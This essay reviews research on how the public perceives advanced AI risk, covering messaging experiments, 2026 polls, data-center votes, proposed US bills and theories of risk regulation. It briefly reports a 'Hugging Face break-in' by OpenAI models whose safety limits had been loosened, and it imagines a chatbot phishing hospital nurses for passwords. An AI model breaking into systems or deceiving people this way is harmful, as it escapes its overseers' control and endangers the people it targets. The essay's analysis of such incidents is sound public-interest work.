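In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. After the group removed the counterarguments, the average change became positive. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to present the case for AI risk fairly, though 40 people are too few to establish how large the effect is.

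A longer event with real counterarguments went differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

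The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody intervened in AI development. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% gave the same answer both times. The answers were ranges up to 20 points wide, so the average would rise by roughly six points if a third of the people moved up one range and hardly anyone else moved.

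| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, perhaps because they had the most to learn. They may also have been the most willing to give the answer the speaker hoped for. The fall among experts comes from two people.

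The main problem is that people who spend an evening on a book with that title are unlike the general public, and their first answers show it. AI researchers answering a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of his audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about half of the 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to complete the second. There was also no comparison group, and the speaker was a co-author. The event shows that an interested audience can become somewhat more worried in an hour, but not how an uninterested audience would respond.

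### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to avoid catastrophic messages, even if these raise concern. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups of the population.

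Their method was a forced choice. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages, from which she picked the most and the least compelling. A message therefore appeared about 15 × 4 / 18, or 3.3, times per person. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores balance out around zero. Some message has to come first and another last, whether all 18 work well or none work at all. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without any message, 14% after one about extinction and 18% after one about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message worked, while a forced choice between the two would rank it last, and both results would be correct.

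| What people saw | What they answered | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines about catastrophe | How likely AI is to cause one, or be able to | People who saw none | Up about a quarter of a point out of five |
| A frightening article | How high the existential risk is | People who saw none | "Extremely high" up from 2% to 9% |
| One short argument | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Their own earlier answer | Up 1.3 points |
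| An hour-long event | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Their own earlier answer | Up 6 points |
| Messages on six themes | Which is most and least compelling | The other messages | Extinction last |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the middle columns, because belief, concern and willingness to act are different things. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 10% and lie awake worrying about her job, but not write to her representative about either. The forced choice also relied on how compelling the messages seemed, and the argument about music suggests that this is a poor guide to their actual effect.

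Trippenbach and colleagues favour jobs as a theme, but people in their focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore get people's attention without leading them to political action. Trippenbach and Scala also have a stake in the subject, because they work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. That stake doesn't explain the low score for extinction, since people in AI safety would presumably have liked it to do better.

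### When a warning comes true

Messages about catastrophic risk also differ in the reason they give for taking it seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

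Details of the Hugging Face break-in became public before the second round, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of it. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

This is the most direct evidence that a demonstration can succeed where a warning fails, but it is weak. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial readings. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction and by calling AI dehumanizing instead of saying it makes people dumber. AI Impacts did find something similar by a different method. Of its eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates. One reader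 suggested a less interesting explanation for this result. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at 5%, so someone who started at 20% may have moved towards that figure.

Incidents don't convince everyone either. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how OpenAI's announcement divided people over whether the company was admitting a fault or seeking publicity. People who think it was seeking publicity will see a more alarming incident as more effective advertising.

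### Advice for communicators

Most advice drawn from this research is only partly tested, because hardly any experiments have compared two demonstrations of AI and then asked participants about the risks of advanced AI.

The best-supported recommendation is to avoid giving the AI a human name, face or manner. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, presenting the AI as the humanlike Morgan led more people to trust it with every kind of problem. Chen and colleagues' video presenting language models as companions led viewers to credit the models with more reasoning and feeling. Both experiments were randomised, but neither measured concern about catastrophe. A humanlike AI might well frighten people more, but it would do so by suggesting that the machine thinks and feels as they do, which is a poor basis for judging which computer systems it can break into.

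Demonstrations should use tasks hard enough that a weaker model would fail them, because success on an easy task is almost no evidence of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants raised their estimates of an AI's ability more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. But people who think more highly of an AI's ability may not worry much more. The link between perceived ability and worry was weak among the Germans in Brauner and colleagues' survey.

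A single demonstration shows how good a system is, but not how fast systems are improving. To see that, people need results on the same task from different dates. Anthropic's shop, for example, was losing money in the spring of 2025 and had largely stopped doing so by the end of the year. Two dates may not be enough, though. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks in six months. Someone who expects the same one-hour gain every six months would predict seven-hour tasks in three years, but if the length keeps doubling, the AI will be able to do 64-hour tasks. A series of four or five results would make the curve visible, though no one seems to have tested whether seeing one changes people's minds. A communicator who shows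 such a series also has to pick a task on which progress is typical, not the one on which it is fastest.

Communicators should also say what a demonstration doesn't show. Descriptions of the Hugging Face break-in should mention that OpenAI had loosened the models' safety limits. In the first days, they should also have mentioned how little anyone outside the company knew. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had not explained how the models worked together or how its own controls might have failed. The evidence on whether such candour persuades people is mixed. Johanna's results suggest that credibility helps. AI Impacts' first round suggests that listing objections without replies can turn people against the argument, while people at Harvard who heard objections together with replies still became more worried. Answering the objections therefore looks better than either hiding them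 or only listing them, though the main reason for candour is that it gives people an accurate account.

Finally, a familiar task needs an explicit link to a particular larger hazard. A person who has watched a chatbot draft a tactful email to her landlord may never think that it could also write to every nurse in a hospital by name, posing as the IT department and asking for a password. The American workers with an algorithmic boss didn't connect their experience with public policy on their own, but comments that spelled out the connection did sway them. Engagious recommends a script that goes from present problems to the break-in and then to future risks, and reports that it worked for men and women of both ideologies. This evidence is only suggestive, and a proper test would show everyone the chatbot drafting the landlord email but explain the hospital scam to only half of them.

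### Choosing a message because it works

Critics could object that choosing messages for their effect is manipulation. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want worry about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because they believe much of the public may be unable to engage with that risk directly. They note that a vivid story, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be".

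Every message has to emphasize something, so a campaigner who talks about jobs to people worried about jobs isn't deceiving them. A message is deceptive when it depends on the audience believing something false, as when a story about a rare kind of death persuades people only because they think such deaths are common. Saying how rare they are would fix this, but might also make the story less persuasive.

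Recruiting people for one purpose and using their support for another is also misleading. Someone who signs a petition to protect jobs may be happy with a retraining fund, which would do nothing to keep an AI system under control. She could fairly feel cheated if the organisers counted her signature as support for limiting the most powerful models. A communicator can check for this by asking whether the message would still persuade people who knew why he chose it. An organiser would pass this test if he told people that he worries about their jobs and worries even more about losing control of AI.

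The same standard applies to people who want to calm the public. Microsoft was also choosing how to frame AI when it spoke of "social entertainment," and so are companies whose advertisements show AI planning a birthday party.

### The cost of false alarms

Some critics would rather people stopped warning about extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that fearmongering about existential risk was not constructive. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, and its title refers to the familiar principle that the bigger a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

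A simple calculation supports the principle but also shows how following it could lose an audience. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so spending $1 billion to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile whenever the disaster's probability exceeds 0.1%. But if communicators sound the alarm at every risk just above that threshold, no disaster will follow about 999 of every 1,000 alarms, even though each alarm was reasonable. If 5% of the remaining listeners stop paying attention after each false alarm, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) will still be listening after 20.

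It is also politically dangerous to let people gain influence by predicting disasters without evidence, because those with the most frightening story will win, whether or not it is true. AI companies may be hurting their own reputations with such predictions. Straight Arrow quotes a commentator, Klingebiel, who thinks executives have brought the backlash against AI on themselves by telling people that their products are powerful, dangerous and about to destroy jobs.

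Some false alarms are plain errors, which are easy to correct. Straight Arrow, for example, published an article explaining that AI did not hack the NSA, an American intelligence agency. Conditional forecasts, such as Amodei's one-year warning in September 2026 about a swarm of AI agents, are harder to correct. If nothing has happened by September 2027, the safeguards may have worked, the risk may always have been small, or the world may have been lucky. Most people will remember only that he said a year. Forecasters can limit the damage by giving a probability, stating the conditions next to the date, and saying in advance what evidence would convince them they were wrong.

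## From perceived risk to public support for oversight

By the autumn of 2026, Americans were using AI more than ever, and large majorities wanted somebody to restrain it. The polls are therefore an obvious way to test the idea that everyday use makes people complacent.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC in which nearly two-thirds of adults (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that almost three-quarters of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that support for more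 regulation had risen six points since December 2025. The table adds results from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Poll | When, and how many adults | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 | Speed of AI development | Too fast: 64% |
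| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | Extremely or very important: about 80% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned: 38%; somewhat: 35% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | Support: 86%; oppose: 9% |
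| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 | Whether slower development would be good or bad | Good: 55%; bad: 13% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Navigator | Early October | More or less regulation of AI | More: 66%; less: 12% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried AI would act on its own to harm people, but preferred slowing its development to stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

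The wording of these questions matters. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival, so not all of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll expect a catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Comparing different polls is also risky. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC put the figure at 64%, and a poll of registered voters reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) put it at about half. Because the polls differed in their samples and methods, these figures don't establish that Americans were becoming less concerned. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that results depend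 heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when.

### Frequent users want rules too

In these polls, many people who use AI every day still worry about it. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who love the technology. In a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents.

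The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups survey answers from 1,320 adults, collected in June and July, by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it from once to a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
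|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its impact on education will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more optimistic than others about AI overall and about education, where a chatbot can help them personally. They were as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs and privacy, where the harm usually comes from what employers and companies do with AI. This fits the idea that people feel safe with a tool they control, and suggests this feeling doesn't extend to every other use of AI. The survey had no question about loss of control, so it can't show whether frequent users discount that danger.

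Using AI may also contribute little to the gaps, because people who dislike it tend to avoid it. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults.

National trends can't show whether everyday use lowers support for limits on AI either. According to Rutgers, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. If starting to use AI made a person eight percentage points less likely to want limits on it, roughly the effect in the British experiment with ChatGPT, then 22% of adults newly using it would lower national support by 0.22 × 8, or less than two points. A month of bad news could hide a change that small. Rising support for regulation therefore shows that everyday use hasn't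 made the public complacent, but concern may still be slightly lower than it would have been without everyday use.

### Why concern rose

Finding out when opinion changed requires asking the same question over time. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports answers to a question that Pew has asked since 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) provides another series, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier figures.

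| Question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's own daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
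| Annenberg: AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Concern clearly rose on two of these questions between 2025 and 2026, but by less than the headlines suggest. Gallup's figure only returned to its 2023 level, and Pew's hardly changed after 2023. Although Pew's average stayed flat, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

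Everyday experience is a poor explanation for the rise. The largest jump in Pew's surveys came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026), in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release, when most people had heard about chatbots but never used one. Experiments have also tended to find that using AI either reassures people or changes little. Being required to use AI might have a different effect, because a worker told to use a chatbot has less control over it than someone looking for a recipe. Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults say their job requires AI, and that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026, but nobody has shown that workers required to use it account for the anger.

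Warnings from the people who run AI companies reached the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69% of respondents had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But the share who said AI has a negative impact on society was only three points higher than in August, a difference that could easily be chance in polls of about 1,300 people. Quinnipiac's question about daily life showed no rise between March and September. That question may be a poor measure of the warnings' effect, since someone can take a warning about extinction seriously without expecting AI to make daily life worse.

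The effect of incidents is even harder to see. Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, around the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is useful mainly as a baseline. It found that general opinion of AI had not worsened since the spring. By the time of the next polls, the public had heard about the break-in, a researcher's resignation and the executives' warnings, often in the same article. Reuters' account of its poll mentions all three.

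Fear for jobs fits the timing better, because it was already growing before the summer. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30. That age group also turned against AI the fastest. But both opinions may come from an overall feeling about AI, so that people who come to dislike it also expect it to destroy jobs.

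Politics complicates all these explanations. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, even though both groups could read about the same incidents. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, as Ortutay and Sanders note, and his opponents may have become more worried partly for that reason. But American party politics can't fully explain the trend, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the week of the September warnings.

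These surveys can't show how much each cause contributed to the rise. That would require asking the same people every month about specific dangers, including loss of control, and recording which news they had seen and how they used AI. Annenberg's study comes closest, because 1,241 people took part in both rounds. Over the study's four months, the only clear change in opinion was a 12-point rise in opposition to data centers in people's own areas.

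### Who wants to slow or ban advanced AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines the last step, from perceived risk to support for oversight, using a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. Respondents rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Their perceived risk is the average of the four answers.

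The researchers measured support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI. The slowdown questions covered public campaigns and government regulation, and the ban questions covered AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was above the midpoint of 4 for both, at 4.79 for slowing down and 4.71 for bans.

They then estimated how support changes with each attitude, holding constant the other attitudes and characteristics such as age, sex, income and politics. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

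| One standard deviation more of this | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. Demographic characteristics and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

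The result for government should be read with caution because two of the three questions behind it asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, not whether people trust them. On the one question about trust, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they usually trusted companies and AI more as well. Trust in government went with slightly more support only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and AI. A campaign that raised trust in every institution might therefore reduce demand for oversight.

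The study's measure of exposure to AI is the most relevant to the claim about everyday use. People who more often encountered AI, or news and stories about it, were less supportive of slowing it down (−0.16), but not clearly less supportive of bans. They trusted AI considerably more (a correlation of 0.49) but saw only slightly less risk in it (−0.11). The link between exposure and support for slowing AI down disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust. If everyday AI weakens support for oversight, it may be mainly by increasing trust in AI, and only a little by making disaster seem less likely. However, the measure combines using AI with hearing about it, and those could have opposite effects.

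These results don't establish that perceived risk causes support, since resentment of the companies could produce both. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would make perceived risk and support for bans look related. The questions on slowing AI down limit this problem by including one that opposed regulation, and the answers to them were somewhat less strongly linked to perceived risk. The study also averages fear of extinction with fear of ordinary harm, so it can't show whether fear of extinction matters more.

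### Why 86% support may not pass a law

A poll on regulation counts everyone equally, including people who had never thought about the subject until the pollster asked. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Navigator measured it by asking people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October.

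AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). It ranked last of 13 issues in the September poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold reported. That poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so its sponsor had no reason to want a low ranking.

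A politician has good reason to care more about an issue's salience than about how many people support a policy. Suppose 86% of a district's 100,000 voters support safety standards for AI companies and 9% oppose them. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, and 15% of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry or invest in it, that is 860 supporters and 1,350 opponents. A representative who sides with the majority would lose a net 490 votes. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a proposal to extend the checks failed in the Senate.

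Companies also have more influence over issues that few voters follow, because hardly anyone notices what they win. Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. People also have little reason to write to the government if they doubt it will help, and CBS News reported in May 2026 that two-thirds of Americans doubted government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately.

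Between August and October, AI's salience nearly doubled, while general opinion of it barely changed. The warnings and incidents of those months may mostly have led people who were already uneasy about AI to rank it higher among their concerns. If so, a study that measures only how dangerous people think AI is would miss much of the effect of warnings.

### Data centers and the bills in Congress

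Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, is widespread and strong. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in early summer, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Heavy users of AI were nearly as likely to oppose them (60%) as non-users (64%). Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports public concern about the effects on electricity prices, power cuts and water supplies.

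Governments responded quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that by August protesters had rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

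Opponents in these votes mainly objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution rather than the risks of advanced AI, and a company that can't build in one town may build in another. But the votes do show that people can use AI every day and still vote against the data centers it runs on. A data center is also much easier to oppose than an AI model. Residents can see a data center and connect it with a bill, and their council can refuse the permit, but they can't see a model in testing and their town can't stop it.

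Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
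| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

Measured against public opinion, the first of these probably looks too weak, since 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted companies to meet independent safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching proposal, had one Republican backer, although Navigator found that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

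Low salience is only one possible explanation for this gap between support and action. The president opposes slowing AI down, Congress is slow on most subjects, and lawmakers may doubt that they know how to regulate AI well. The comparison with data centers is also imperfect, because voters decided the ballot measures themselves. Still, AI's growing salience should strengthen the bills' chances if it lasts, though an issue that rose from 7% to 21% in ten months could fall just as quickly.

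### Should oversight follow public fear?

So far this leaves open whether lawmakers *should* do what the public wants. Long before chatbots, scholars of risk disagreed about that.

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who would soon join the Supreme Court, argued for more distance between risk regulation and public opinion. He thought that public alarm, the strict laws passed in response and regulators' caution about uncertain science reinforced one another, so that the country spent heavily on tiny risks and neglected larger ones. In one of his examples, removing the last of the pollution from a mostly clean waste site in New Hampshire would cost $9.3 million. The work would raise the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted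 a small, respected group of civil servants, with some protection from political pressure, to compare risks across agencies and set priorities.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein shares much of this view. In 1999 he and the economist Timur Kuran described how fear of a danger can grow as people repeat what they hear and then take the amount of talk as evidence that the danger is great. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that people who vividly imagine a terrible outcome often stop asking how probable it is. He wants officials to weigh costs and benefits so that they don't base policy on panic. Yet he also supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so his position doesn't imply that regulators should ignore advanced AI.

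Paul Slovic, whose studies of dread shaped the research on perceived risk, interprets the same evidence differently. He accepts that laypeople get facts wrong, but thinks they are expressing values that experts leave out when they rate a risk as worse because it is involuntary, unfair or a threat to future generations. Experts who rely on numbers also make value judgments, because they have to choose what to count. Slovic points out that coal mining in the United States became safer over one period when measured by deaths per ton of coal, but more dangerous when measured by deaths per miner. A miner and a mine owner may disagree about which measure matters.

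If the public underrates advanced AI risk, as the claim about everyday demonstrations predicts, a government that follows public opinion will do too little. Breyer's civil servants could act before voters demand it, but they might also do nothing, because experts disagree about AI far more than they did about the New Hampshire soil. Many of the people who know the most about AI work for the companies, and people tend to see less risk in what they manage themselves, so regulators insulated from the public would still be exposed to the industry's influence. Slovic's view also faces a difficulty, since people who are calm only because AI has never caused them an everyday mishap are not expressing a value that a government should respect.

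If the public overrates the risk, following public opinion could delay medical treatments and leave people poorer for no benefit, which is the kind of waste Breyer had in mind. Defenders of strict rules can reply that a legislature can repeal a bad law but can't undo a loss of control over AI. That difference matters, though deaths caused by delayed treatments can't be undone either. Another reply, in the style of Slovic, is that people may refuse even a small risk if a few companies impose it on everyone without asking.

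Separating values from estimates resolves part of the dispute, because the public can set the limit on acceptable risk while experts estimate the actual risk. Suppose voters would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, but believe the chance is 1 in 10. If tests showed that the chance was 1 in a million, a regulator could approve the model and still respect the voters' values. If voters instead thought the model was harmless because their chatbot is, but tests showed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the same values would require the regulator to block it.

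No existing test can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely, so experts who estimate it rely partly on judgment. The level of risk people will accept isn't fixed either, and may depend on how they feel about AI at the time. Still, it is better to have experts estimate the risk and the public decide how much is acceptable than to use a poll for both.

A regulator with some independence also seems close to what Americans want, as long as elected politicians set its goals and can replace its leaders. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

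### Informing opinion without relying on personal use

People don't seem to learn much about AI just by using it. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all respondents. Random guessing would get about 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works.

A citizens' assembly gives a small group, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, time to hear experts, question them and agree on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In 2019, researchers tried the method on AI with two citizens' juries in England. The 36 jurors spent five days considering whether an AI should be able to explain its decisions. They generally preferred accuracy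 to explanations in health care but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice, a distinction that would not have shown up in a poll on whether people want AI to explain itself.

An assembly on advanced AI risk would be harder to run fairly. Organisers could easily change the outcome by choosing only experts who put the chance of catastrophe near zero, or only those who put it near certainty, so they would have to invite both and let the members question them together. The assembly would also inform only its few dozen members, unless the millions outside it trusted the result.

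AI might let more people take part in setting AI policy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with AI agents playing other citizens, let an agent interview them and argue on their behalf, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, but having an agent speak for them closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. People's views changed more when they took part directly, which matters if the purpose is to inform them. In separate tests with simulated citizens, agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence over the outcome, so a system like this could favour people who write better instructions.

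Incident reporting addresses a different weakness of personal experience, which is that almost nobody experiences a rare harm. A public register would combine the experience of millions of users. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. A register needs to include how often people use the systems as well as how often the systems fail, or readers can't tell how rare a failure is. It should also include failed attempts at harm and incidents inside companies, which users would never see. Nobody yet knows whether such reports make people's estimates of risk more accurate or only make people more anxious.

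Public testing would help people judge what a system could do at its worst. Driving to work doesn't show people how well a car would protect them in a crash, so governments crash-test cars and publish the ratings. In a survey question, AIPI (2026), a polling and policy group, described how federal experts were working with major companies to test advanced AI models before release, for instance on whether they could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. If the government published results that people could compare across models, someone who uses AI only for recipes could see how its more dangerous abilities were changing. Some details would have to stay secret, since a full account of how a model helped design a weapon would help others design one. Car ratings also work because engineers know fairly well what happens in a crash, but an AI test could leave out a serious danger, and a good score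 would then falsely reassure people.
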